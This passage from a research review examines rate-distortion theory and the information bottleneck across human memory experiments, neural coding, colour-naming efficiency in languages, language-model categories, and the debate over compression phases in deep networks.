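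People noticed changes better in the feature they had used for sorting. The fitted capacity was almost the same in both groups, at 4.16 and 4.06 bits, but the penalties for errors differed. When angle determined the subspecies, the model stretched differences in angle 1.25 times as much as differences in width. When width determined it, the model stretched both about equally. People seem to have found angle easier to notice from the start, and the task changed the relative weight of the two features.

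The cost function had 20 fitted parameters, so its exact shape is weak evidence. The comparison between the groups is more convincing, because they saw the same kinds of plants and differed only in what they had to do with them. It also supports the view that people represent a less useful feature less precisely rather than leaving it out. People needed both features for the memory trials, so ignoring one would have hurt their performance. The sorting feature was useful on every trial, which made it worth representing somewhat more precisely. The effect was modest, and each person contributed only 44 memory trials.

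Van den Berg and Ma analysed three experiments that varied relevance more directly, by telling people which items they were likely to be asked about. In one, a cue marked an item three times as likely to be tested as any other. In the other two, an item's chance of being tested ranged from zero to certainty. People remembered the likelier items more precisely. A model in which people divided their memory resources to minimise a loss function fitted better than one in which they divided them in proportion to these chances. However, the comparison leaves open whether the total amount of resources was fixed or optimised.

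For 8 of the 47 people, the items least likely to be tested were not worth remembering at all under the model, and these people's answers about those items were indistinguishable from guesses. This is some of the clearest evidence that people discard what matters least, although with few answers per person, a very weak memory could also look like guessing.

### Making one kind of error more expensive

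The most direct test of goal-dependence is to keep the stimuli the same and change the penalties for errors. One of Sims's nine datasets came from such an experiment, in which people identified tones of different loudness for points they could exchange for money. In one condition, they lost the same number of points for every error. In the other, they lost more for overestimating the loudness than for underestimating it. The fitted cost function was symmetrical in the first condition and clearly asymmetrical in the second. Because the experimenters set the payoffs, this is better evidence than a cost function inferred from errors alone. But it does not show that the payoffs changed how the tones sounded. People may have heard the tones the same way in both conditions and given lower answers in the second to avoid the larger penalty.

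*Visual Working Memory as Decision Making* (Lerch and Sims, 2015) separated these two possibilities. Twelve people saw one or three coloured targets on a table-top screen and, after the targets disappeared, had to touch where one had been. A hit earned 10 cents. In one session, people lost 20 cents for touching beyond the target but nothing for falling short. In the other, the penalty was for falling short. On other trials, mixed in at random and with no money at stake, the target reappeared slightly nearer or further away, and people judged which way it had moved. If the penalties had changed memory itself, these judgements would have shifted too.

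People aimed away from the penalty, and more strongly when they had three targets to remember and so were less certain. Their judgements about the reappearing targets did not shift significantly. Nine of the twelve said they had deliberately aimed to one side. The penalties evidently changed how people used their memories, but there was no sign that they changed the memories themselves. A small change could have gone unnoticed with only twelve people.

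This result is compatible with rate-distortion theory, which covers the whole path from stimulus to action without specifying where a bias enters. It also fits the example of the forager who correctly believes that nine in ten brown mushrooms are edible and still refuses them. Keeping memory neutral was useful here because the same people faced the opposite penalty on another day.

Usefulness and penalties for error thus seem to have different effects. People remembered a feature or an item more precisely when the task made it more useful, as goal-relative resolution predicts. When the task penalized errors in one direction more heavily, they adjusted their actions, which does not support the bolder claim that goals make representations false.

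### How neurons could compress

None of these experiments shows how a brain could carry out the calculation. Jakob and Gershman (2023), in *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory*, describe a simple network that could. Each neuron in it stands for one possible value t of the stimulus, and whichever neuron fires determines what the network currently represents. Given a stimulus x, the neuron for t fires with a probability proportional to

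exp(−βd(x,t) + w(t)).

The first term is the input caused by the stimulus, and w(t) is the neuron's baseline excitability. If w(t) equals the logarithm of p(t), this is exactly the optimal encoder in rate-distortion theory. The network can learn w(t) by a local rule in which a neuron becomes more excitable when it fires and slowly less excitable when it does not. The parameter β is a gain that controls how strongly the neurons respond to the stimulus. The network raises the gain when its information rate is below capacity and lowers it when the rate is above capacity.

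These rules account for several known features of memory. Neurons for common or recent stimuli fire more easily, so the network's memories drift towards those stimuli, as people's do. A longer delay before recall uses more of the capacity and reduces precision, while a longer rest between trials restores it. The model also predicts that the pull of the previous trial should be stronger when people have more to remember, which Jakob and Gershman confirmed in existing data on memory for colour.

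They fitted the model to one experiment and then applied it to seven others without refitting. In all seven, it did better than an earlier neural model and two versions of itself that lacked the adjustable gain or the learned excitability. None of the four models was clearly best on the experiment used for fitting.

Jakob and Gershman also reanalysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys that had to remember a location. The monkeys were more accurate after a trial with a large error, as they should be if the gain rises when the network is below capacity. Errors also tended to be smaller in sessions with higher estimated gain (correlation −0.32). Both findings fit the model, but a monkey might also pay more attention after a mistake, and a correlation cannot show that gain controls accuracy. Because they used a standard cost function for directions on a circle, their results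 are evidence about whether neurons compress efficiently, but provide little evidence about whether the cost function reflects what the animal wants.

Other neural work uses the information bottleneck with the future as the target variable. In 2015, Palmer and colleagues used this approach to study the retina and found that groups of its cells carry nearly as much information about upcoming visual input as the input's regularities allow. Strouse and Schwab proposed this kind of target for sensory neurons. The retinal finding suggests that selection for usefulness begins in the eye. But predicting what will happen next helps with almost any goal, so a retina that predicts well could serve many different goals equally.

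### Perception in a complicated world

Laboratory tasks involve a few features, while an animal's surroundings can be in an enormous number of states. Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, asked how the resources needed for perception grow with that number. In their model, an organism meets N equally likely states. Correct perception carries no penalty, and each possible confusion carries a penalty drawn at random. Each bit the organism perceives adds a further penalty, and evolution favours the lowest total. They found two regimes, and the boundary between them is the penalty for the least harmful confusion.

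In the high-fidelity regime, the organism needs an average distortion below that boundary. Even the mildest error exceeds this average, so the organism must usually identify the state exactly. Suppose every error has a distortion of at least 1 and the organism can tolerate an average of 0.1. It can then be wrong at most one time in ten, which requires at least 8.5 bits for a thousand states and 17.5 bits for a million. The required rate grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of states.

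In the low-fidelity regime, the organism can tolerate an average distortion above the boundary. The required rate then levels off as the number of states grows, because the organism can ignore most of the added detail. For example, suppose that for any given state, one confusion in eight is mild enough to accept. An organism with only 32 randomly chosen percepts will have an acceptable one for more than 98% of states. Storing which percept applies takes 5 bits, whether the world has a thousand states or a billion.

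Marzen and DeDeo conclude that when environments rapidly grow more complex, well-adapted organisms should end up close to the boundary, just able to make the finest distinctions that matter. Perceiving more accurately than that takes more and more resources as complexity grows, but the resources needed at the boundary stay the same.

They used random costs to study a world without structure, and did not measure the costs of any real animal. The levelling-off depends on new states bringing their share of harmless confusions. That assumption is reasonable for an animal with a few fixed needs, for which most new plants are more things not to eat. It would fail for an animal that had to treat each new plant differently, because hardly any confusion would then be harmless.

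## Are human concepts and word meanings efficiently compressed?

People can tell apart far more colours than they have words for. A speaker who calls a mushroom "brown" leaves out its exact shade, so the listener learns the colour only approximately. In *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) proposed that languages compress colours into words almost as efficiently as the information bottleneck allows.

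### Naming as a bottleneck problem

In their model, a speaker who sees a colour forms a meaning, which is a probability distribution centred on that colour and spread over similar shades to represent uncertainty in perception. The meaning is the source X, the word is the representation T, and the colour the speaker has in mind is the target Y. A naming system is an encoder, p(t|x). The listener hears t and forms the belief p(y|t), an average of the meanings speakers express with that word.

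As in the general theory, the listener's belief gets closer to the speaker's meaning as I(T;Y) rises, so an efficient language minimises I(X;T) − βI(T;Y). Researchers in this field call I(X;T) a vocabulary's complexity and I(T;Y) its accuracy or informativeness.

Suppose there are only four hues, equally common and arranged in a circle: red, yellow, green and blue. A speaker who sees one of them gives it a probability of 0.7 and each of its neighbours 0.15. A language with one word for red and yellow and another for green and blue conveys 0.39 bits about the hue. A language that pairs red with green and yellow with blue conveys only 0.12 bits. Both vocabularies have a complexity of 1 bit. Efficient words group similar colours because the meanings of similar colours overlap.

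The target here is the colour itself, not whether a fruit is ripe or a mushroom is safe. What people use colours for enters the model only through p(x), which represents how often they need to talk about each colour.

### Colour words in 111 languages

Zaslavsky and colleagues used the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, and added similar data for English. They left 15 of the survey's languages out of the scoring because some chips had too few responses. They measured similarity between colours with a standard model of colour vision in which distances roughly match perceived differences.

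For each language, they found the best-fitting β and calculated how far the language fell short of the optimum, which was 0.18 bits on average. To test whether any sensible vocabulary would do as well, they generated 1,800 artificial ones, each with 3 to 20 randomly placed, compact categories. These fell short by 0.33 bits on average. Compact categories therefore account for some of the efficiency, but real languages are closer to the limit.

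They also made 39 altered versions of each language's colour-naming system by shifting its categories around the hue circle. Each version kept the number of words and the pattern of boundaries, but the boundaries fell in different places. In 93% of the languages, the real system was more efficient than all 39 altered versions. So the location of the boundaries matters, which is harder to explain as a side effect of having tidy categories.

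They estimated how often people need each colour from the naming data itself, which is a weakness because it risks circularity. To guard against this, they made the estimate from four fifths of the languages and scored the rest. They also repeated the analysis assuming that people need all colours equally often. The shortfall rose to 0.24 bits, still well below the 0.36 bits of the random vocabularies under the same assumption. But the actual categories then looked much less like the optimal ones, with the difference between them rising from 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale where 0 means identical. The evidence that languages are efficient is therefore stronger than the evidence that the theory can predict which categories a language will have.

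The bottleneck also predicts blurred boundaries, because its best encoders are usually random. An earlier theory, which measured complexity by the number of words, predicted sharp boundaries. It matched the most common name for each chip about as well as the bottleneck did, but matched the full spread of answers much worse. However, the data combine answers from many speakers. If each person draws a sharp line between green and blue, but in a slightly different place, the combined boundary will still look blurred.

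### How a vocabulary grows

At low β, the most efficient language has one word for all colours. As β rises, the most efficient language gains new categories at a series of critical values. A new category starts out rare and becomes distinct gradually, so the theory predicts regions of colour that speakers name inconsistently.

The languages Agarabi and Dyimini each have six main colour categories, but Dyimini speakers agree on a word for blue much more than Agarabi speakers do. At their best-fitting values of β, both languages fall just past the point where a blue category appears, with Dyimini slightly further along. For Culina, the theory correctly predicts a weak green category that is not the most common name for any colour chip.

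The order in which categories appear roughly follows the sequence that the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay proposed in 1969: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. The main mismatch is yellow, which comes first in the bottleneck's sequence, whereas the simplest languages in the survey have words for black, white and red but no dominant word for yellow. The same error appears when all colours are equally common, so Zaslavsky and colleagues attribute it to the uneven way the chips fill the colour space. Alternatively, they suggest that the simplest languages may be efficient but not optimal.

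The researchers interpret the average best-fitting β of 1.03 as a slight preference for accuracy over simplicity. That interpretation depends on how much perceptual uncertainty the model assumes. When they replaced their variance of 64 with 500, a value from earlier studies, the average β rose to 1.77, because more uncertainty raises the minimum β at which words are worth the added complexity. The fitted β is therefore useful for ordering languages by complexity, but it is weak evidence of how much speakers value being understood.

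Comparing living languages also gives only indirect evidence about how any one of them developed. Simulations suggest that more than one process may make a vocabulary efficient, so its efficiency is not enough to identify the process that produced it. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The resulting codes balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, provided that the networks communicated with discrete signals. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that communication combined with repeated learning by new generations produced efficient, human-like systems more clearly than either process alone.

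### Useful words and informative words

A word can be informative without being useful for a given task. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, give the example of a passenger who has only two words to help an inattentive driver go straight. The most useful words mean "straight" and "veering". The most informative words divide the circle of steering angles into two halves. If the acceptable range is 10 degrees wide and every angle is equally common, the useful pair conveys only 0.18 bits about the angle, while the informative pair conveys 1 bit. The informative pair is worse for this task, but it could help later if the driver needs to know left from right.

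Tucker and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks, a speaker and a listener, to maximise

λ_U × utility − λ_I × (average divergence between the speaker's and listener's meanings) − λ_C × I(X;T).

The three weights control how much usefulness, informativeness and simplicity count. In a colour game, the speaker saw a noisy version of a colour and sent a signal, and the listener had to pick the colour from a pair. After the networks had learned the game, the researchers gradually raised λ_C, the weight on simplicity. The networks' vocabularies shrank, but they stayed close to the information bottleneck's limit and covered the range of complexity found in human languages.

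These vocabularies were also more like human ones than those of networks trained for utility alone. Their average difference from the closest human match was 0.15, against 0.42 and 0.38 for two kinds of utility-trained network. Some of the resemblance came from showing the networks each colour at a frequency estimated from human naming, but this was done in both kinds of training, so it does not explain the gap between them.

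The colour game weighted utility and informativeness equally, so it could not separate their effects. A second game varied the weight on informativeness, using photographs that each had about 36 names supplied by English speakers. The researchers trained the networks on images covering a fifth of the common names and tested them on images of other things. Networks with more weight on informativeness did better on the unfamiliar images. But their signals were arranged most like English word representations when the networks were about as informative as English speakers. Beyond that point the resemblance declined.

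A vocabulary tailored to one task can thus be efficient for it but fail when the task changes. Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, reached a compatible result for conversations where the right word depends on context. Vocabularies with human-like properties emerged when both the immediate task and general informational constraints shaped them.

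### Human categories and language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this view that human meanings are efficient. It compares people with more than 40 language models, using classic psychology experiments on categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and include ratings of how typical items are of their categories. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin.

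A language model represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. The researchers sorted these points into as many clusters as there were human categories, using k-means, an algorithm that groups points around cluster centres. They measured the clusters' agreement with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

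This agreement is probably real, but its strength is uncertain. The human categories determined which layer counted as best. For the models' input embeddings, which involve no such choice, the main text gives an average score of about 0.45, but no score in the paper's detailed list is above 0.29.

Agreement on typicality was weaker. The researchers checked whether typical items had embeddings closer to that of the category's name. The correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models that generate text, but between 0.35 and 0.44 for Word2Vec, a much older and simpler method. A model with a low correlation might still represent typicality in some way other than distance from the category's name.

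### Testing the claim that people are less efficient

The most striking result concerns compression. Shani and colleagues scored each set of categories by

I(X;T) + β × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its category),

where X is the item, T is its category and β is 1. Lower scores are better. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. The researchers concluded that language models compress more efficiently than people, at the expense of nuance.

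Shani and colleagues say they had no target variable Y, so their score uses closeness within a category as a substitute for preserved meaning. This makes it a rate-distortion measure, and its result depends on whether squared distance between embeddings is the right distortion for people. The study doesn't show that it is. A model might place a bat and a robin close together because texts describe both as flying, while a person separates them because only the robin lays eggs.

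The method also favours the models directly. K-means tries to minimise the same squared distance that the score penalises, on the same items. For a given number of clusters, human categories can at best match the lowest distortion k-means could reach. People did not form categories such as "furniture" by minimising distances in a language model. The distortion of the human categories would also differ between models, but the comparison shows a single human score, and the paper does not specify which model's embeddings produced it.

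The other half of the score, I(X;T), depends only on the sizes of the categories. Ten equally large categories have a complexity of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so they cannot score below 3.3 even with no distortion. In a separate comparison of 13 models, the paper reports scores between 1.3 and 2.5, so those models must have had fewer clusters or very unequal ones. If we divide 552 items, the number in the largest of the three datasets, into one group of 462 and nine groups of 10, the complexity falls to 1.2 bits. This division could get a better score than ten sensible categories while being much less useful.

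The balance between complexity and distortion is also arbitrary, because complexity is measured in bits while distortion depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by ten multiplies distortion by a hundred and leaves complexity unchanged. If the values in a model's embeddings are small enough, the best-scoring arrangement puts every item into a single category. Setting β to 1 therefore weights distortion differently across models unless their embeddings share a scale.

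The study shows that clusters fitted to a model's embeddings are more compact in those embeddings than human categories are, but this doesn't mean that people compress inefficiently. The 13-model comparison found no significant correlation between the compression score and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that compression and capability are separate. It could equally mean that the score does not capture the kind of compression that matters, and 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

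### Inefficient, or efficient for something else?

Shani and colleagues suggest that human categories look inefficient because they serve flexible reasoning, such as generalising to new situations and working out causes. A tightly compressed category would lose details that a person might need later. They also caution that their measures are one of many ways to study human abstraction and do not capture all of it.

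Alternatively, people may be efficient for a broader target than closeness in an embedding. Remembering a mushroom's size is wasteful if the target is edibility alone, but not if it also includes price. Flexible use can be accommodated in the same way, by having Y include the many things a person may have to predict or explain. People would then seem inefficient because they were scored on the wrong target.

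Colour naming gives this alternative some support, because the researchers specified a target and people came close to the limit. Tucker and colleagues report that later studies found the same for other parts of vocabulary, including pronouns and names for containers. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) applied the bottleneck test to language models. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of near-optimal trade-offs found in human languages, while the other leading models they tested ended up with simpler systems. Some models may therefore compress more than people do, though that would not necessarily mean they compress more efficiently.

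The alternative is too easy to defend if researchers can choose the target afterwards, since every grouping is optimal for some target. A fair test would fix the target first, such as a list of properties that people infer about unfamiliar animals and objects. It could then compare how much information human categories and models' clusters carry about those properties at the same complexity.

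## Do neural networks learn by discarding irrelevant information?

A neural network trained to label images has a fixed target, the labels in its training data, and its layers are successive representations of the input. In 2015 Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky therefore proposed the information bottleneck as a theory of how such networks learn. In their theory, a good network keeps the information that predicts the label and discards the rest, and this loss explains why it works on examples it has never seen. Later experiments contradicted the theory's broadest claims but also found that networks lost information about parts of the input that did not matter to the task.

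### The information plane

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through an activation function. Let T be the output of one layer. Each layer receives the input X only through the layer before it, so by the data-processing inequality neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y) can rise from one layer to the next. The information plane is a graph with I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point on it, and the point moves as training changes the weights.

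Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, followed these points in a small network. Each input was a pattern of 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 positions on a sphere, giving 4,096 possible inputs. The yes-or-no label depended only on properties of the pattern that don't change when the sphere rotates. These properties divide the patterns into 64 groups, so a minimal sufficient statistic needs at most 6 bits, compared with the input's 12.

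The network's layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2. Each neuron applied the tanh function, which maps its summed input to a value between −1 and 1. To estimate information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded which bin each neuron's output fell into for each of the 4,096 inputs. They repeated the experiment from 50 random sets of starting weights.

Networks trained on 85% of the patterns went through two phases. In the fitting phase, which lasted a few hundred passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. In the compression phase, which lasted thousands more, they lost information about the input while mostly still gaining information about the label. The layers ended up close to the bottleneck's theoretical limit. In networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers also lost information about the label during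 the compression phase.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby believed that deep networks generalise, meaning they perform well on new examples, largely because of compression. They attributed compression to noise in stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. Early in training, different batches pushed the weights in much the same direction. After about 350 passes through the training data, the differences between batches dominated and the weights began to wander. They argued that this wandering, limited only by the need to keep errors low, erases information that isn't needed to predict the labels. If so, ordinary training would produce goal-relative representations without an explicit penalty on information.

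### What caused the compression phase?

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases and then replaced tanh with ReLU, a popular activation function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same contrast in larger networks that classified handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

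They explained the in terms of tanh's saturation. Weights start small and grow during training, and large weights push most sums so far from zero that the outputs are close to −1 or 1. Almost all the outputs then fall into the two outermost bins, so the estimate of I(X;T) drops. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading out as the weights grow.

Saxe and colleagues also tested whether noise caused the compression. They trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example for every update, so the updates have no randomness. The tanh networks still compressed, and the ReLU networks still did not. Networks that never compressed also reached the point at which differences between batches begin to dominate. The theoretical argument was incomplete too. Random wandering makes the final weights differ between training runs, but that does not imply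 that any single trained network loses information about its inputs.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated mutual information incorrectly, and they presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck* and classify 21 studies, of which six observed a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

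### Why the choice of bins decides the result

A small example shows why the studies could disagree. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) trained a single tanh neuron on four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where 3 had one label and the rest had another. If the inputs are equally likely, X has 2 bits of entropy. The neuron learned a threshold near 2.3, so its output was roughly tanh(w(x − 2.3)), with a weight w that grew during training.

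At any weight above zero, the four inputs produce four different outputs. The exact output therefore identifies the input, so I(X;T) is always 2 bits. Sorting the outputs into bins gives different values.

| Weight w | True I(X;T), in bits | Estimate with 30 bins | Estimate with 300 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.5 |

With 30 bins, the estimate rises and then falls, as it would in a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. With 300 bins, it never rises, and it falls less. With enough bins, it would stay at 2 bits for every weight in the table.

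If the input could be any real number, an exact output would identify it to unlimited precision, and I(X;T) would be infinite. Computers round numbers, but very finely. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins as fine as the computer's precision, I(X;T) stayed at 12 bits for most layers throughout training, which is the full entropy of the 4,096 inputs.

ReLU is a partial exception because it can discard information outright, even though it showed no compression phase. With the same threshold, a ReLU neuron would output zero for −3, −1 and 1, and the difference between them would be lost.

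Instead of using bins, some researchers add noise to the outputs for the analysis only, but this has a similar weakness. Suppose a neuron multiplies a Gaussian input of variance 1 by a weight of 3, and a researcher adds noise of variance 1. The estimated information that the output carries about the input is ½ log₂(1 + 3²), or 1.66 bits. If the researcher divides that weight by ten and multiplies the next layer's weight by ten, the network computes the same function and so generalises equally well, but the estimate falls to 0.06 bits.

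### Clustering

The binned estimates did measure a real change in how close together the network places its inputs. In the table, the 30-bin estimate falls when the three inputs that share a label move close together. Goldfeld and colleagues showed the same effect in larger networks. They built networks that add a little random noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and use, so that I(X;T) is finite and describes how the network operates. On handwritten digits, a network with moderate noise made about 50 errors, the same as without noise.

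In a noisy version of the original tanh network, information about the input fell as examples of the same class clustered together, and the binned measure fell too. The researchers then constrained the weights, which prevented tight clusters. Compression almost disappeared, but accuracy on new examples was 98%, compared with 97% before.

Clustering is more like losing resolution than omitting information. Later layers may treat clustered inputs alike, but in a network without noise, a sensitive enough decoder could still tell them apart. Adilova et al. (2026), in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, discuss neural collapse, an extreme form of clustering in which each class shrinks into a tight cluster. They report that attempts to link neural collapse to information compression have been inconclusive. Other geometric measures show compression across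 layers instead of over the course of training. Research reviewed in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that the number of dimensions an image network's signals occupy rises in the early layers and then falls sharply. This is a simplification, but counting dimensions does not show whether the lost ones were irrelevant to the task.

### Networks with coarse outputs

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the problem of bins by limiting each neuron to 256 output values (8 bits), both during and after training. They repeated the original experiment with these networks. The output layer went through a fitting phase and a compression phase in every experiment. The last hidden layer also compressed when the network used tanh, but no hidden layer compressed when it used ReLU.

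The result for the output layer is weak evidence about the rest of the network. A layer trained to answer yes or no must produce similar outputs for most inputs in each class, whatever earlier layers retain. Compression in the hidden layers depended more on the network's size. On handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues found slight compression in ReLU layers when the network included a layer of only two neurons, which limited accuracy to about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95% accuracy and lost almost no information, even when each neuron's output was limited to 8 bits.

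Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, question whether such measurements are reliable. Eight neurons with 8 bits each have about 10¹⁹ possible states. If nearly every example produces a different state, the estimate is just the logarithm of the number of examples. This objection is serious for images, because any dataset is a small sample of the images the network could receive. It is weaker for the original experiment, where the 4,096 patterns are all the possible inputs.

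Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks whose hidden neurons could output only 0 or 1, and focused on layers small enough for their information to be measured. Most of these layers ended training with at least 25% less information about the input than at their peak. In one network trained on handwritten digits, a ten-neuron layer finished with slightly more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, which suggests that it used roughly one pattern per digit. But in the examples they display, information peaked on the first pass through the data, because random binary neurons start out informative. Compression in these networks therefore did not depend on a separate phase after fitting.

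These methods work only for small layers. In *Conjugate Learning Theory*, Qi (2026) still lists estimating mutual information in high-dimensional representations as a major practical problem for the theory. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) nevertheless extends the approach to language models.

### A redefined bottleneck

Another response is to change what counts as complexity. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) bases its version of the information bottleneck on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. Suppose large brown mushrooms and small red ones are edible, while small brown ones and large red ones are not. If all four kinds are equally common, neither colour nor size alone gives any information about edibility, but together they determine it.

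The new complexity term takes each input feature, adds the information it alone gives about the network's correct outputs to the information all the other features give together, and averages these sums over features. The term falls as the outputs come to depend on combinations of features. By this measure, networks with five different activation functions, including ReLU, went through a compression phase, while the ordinary measure showed one only for tanh. Westphal and colleagues report similar patterns in large image networks and in the language model BERT.

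The new complexity term relates input features directly to outputs and does not include the hidden representation T. A network's outputs could come to depend more on combinations of features while its hidden layers discarded nothing. The results therefore do not show that I(X;T) falls during training, though they may well describe something important about learning. The main experiments also use bins, although Westphal and colleagues repeated them with a second estimator.

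### Does compression improve generalisation?

Saxe and colleagues found that networks could generalise well or poorly, whether or not they compressed. Tanh networks compressed and generalised well when trained on plenty of data. When trained on 30% of the data, they still compressed but overfitted, learning chance patterns in the training examples. ReLU networks generalised well without compressing. Linear networks, which have no activation function to saturate, did not compress either, and only some of them generalised well.

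The binary networks gave similarly mixed results. Nothnagel and Geiger compared how much information a layer kept about the input with the network's accuracy on examples held back from training. They made 19 of these comparisons, each for one layer of one type of network on one dataset. More compressed representations went with significantly lower accuracy in 12 comparisons and with higher accuracy in 4, and there was no significant relationship in the other 3. One likely reason is that compression can remove relevant information as well as irrelevant information. Many of the networks had a strong penalty on large weights, which can prevent a network from learning the task at all.

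There is nevertheless a mathematical link between compression and generalisation. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, studied the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new examples than on its n training examples. They proved an upper bound on the gap that they summarise as growing roughly in proportion to

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder; training data)) / n].

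The first term, I(X;T) − I(T;Y), is the information T carries about the input beyond what it carries about the label. In the original mushroom world, it is 2.47 bits for a forager who remembers colour, size and side, and 0.47 bits for one who remembers only colour.

The second term measures how much the encoder depends on its training examples. An earlier conjecture left this term out, and other researchers found a counterexample. Suppose a forager memorises the correct label, "edible" or "poisonous", for every mushroom in a training set, and gives any new mushroom an arbitrary label. The label stored for each mushroom holds at most one bit. The labels are all correct for the training set but useless for new mushrooms. A small I(X;T) therefore does not guarantee generalisation if the encoder has memorised the data.

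Kawaguchi and colleagues tested these quantities on 540 networks trained to classify small photographs. The sum of the two terms had a correlation of 0.85 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.71 for the first term alone. But in a comparison of rankings, the first term averaged over all layers scored 0.85, almost as high as the sum's 0.86. These results are encouraging for the theory, but the researchers had to add noise to the networks' outputs to analyse them, so the estimates may partly reflect clustering.

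*Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) disputes the bound, arguing that it actually depends on the entropies H(T|Y) and H(encoder) and that the claimed rate does not follow from the theorem. Replacing I(X;T|Y) with H(T|Y) makes no difference for a deterministic network, where the two are equal. Replacing the second term with H(encoder) does matter, because the encoder's entropy also includes training randomness unrelated to the data.

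Even if the bound is correct, it does not conflict with the results for binary networks, because it limits the gap between performance on training examples and new ones, not the number of errors. A network with an empty representation has almost no gap, because it performs equally badly on both. Kawaguchi and colleagues also state that controlling this information is one way to control generalisation error but is not necessary.

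### Losing the irrelevant part of the input

To generalise well, a network has to ignore inputs that are pure noise. Saxe and colleagues examined how this happens by building a task in which they knew which inputs were irrelevant. A fixed "teacher" network computed the target from 30 inputs, and another 70 inputs had no effect on the target. They trained a linear network on all 100.

The hidden layer's information about the whole input did not fall. Its information about the 30 relevant inputs rose strongly, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew at first and then declined while the network was still fitting the relevant ones. The network was therefore discarding irrelevant information, which is the kind of compression that matters for goal-relative representation, although its path in the information plane showed no compression phase.

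The total can hide this, as a calculation with two neurons shows. Suppose one neuron responds to a mushroom's freshness and the other to its sheen, and the target depends only on freshness. Both features have a variance of 1, and the researcher adds noise of variance 1 to each neuron.

| Stage of training | Weight on freshness | Weight on sheen | Bits about freshness | Bits about sheen | Total bits |
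|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Late | 3 | 0.3 | 1.66 | 0.06 | 1.72 |

Information about sheen falls by almost nine tenths, yet the total rises because the network has learned to represent freshness more precisely.

This is the most direct evidence in the dispute that ordinary training can shape a representation around a goal. The network was not penalised for keeping information, and the target made the 70 inputs irrelevant. Imaginary noise is also less of a problem here than in the earlier experiments. Rescaling a whole layer changes its estimated information about every input in the same direction, so it cannot explain why information about one group rose while that about the other fell.

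The experiment was a favourable case because the irrelevant inputs were independent of everything useful. Irrelevant features in the world are often correlated with relevant ones and can survive for that reason. The network was also small and linear. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Marylou Gabrié and colleagues found in 2019 that nonlinear ReLU networks can also compress when a task contains both relevant and irrelevant information. But compression can leave some irrelevant information in place, as it did in Torres and colleagues' transcription network, where information about the voice survived.

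### Compression by design

Engineers who want a network to discard information can penalise it for keeping any. The variational information bottleneck, which Alexander Alemi and colleagues introduced, is a practical way to do this. For each input, the encoder produces the mean and variance of a bell curve, and the network draws T at random from that curve. A decoder then predicts Y from T. In the notation used here, training minimises

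average D(p(t|x)‖r(t)) + β × (average log loss),

where r(t) is a fixed, simple distribution, such as a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

The first term equals I(X;T) plus D(p(t)‖r(t)), the divergence between the overall distribution of T and the simple one, so it is never smaller than I(X;T). The second term is β times the decoder's log loss. That loss is never smaller than H(Y|T), so reducing it pushes I(T;Y) up. Both terms are much easier to compute from examples than the mutual information they replace.

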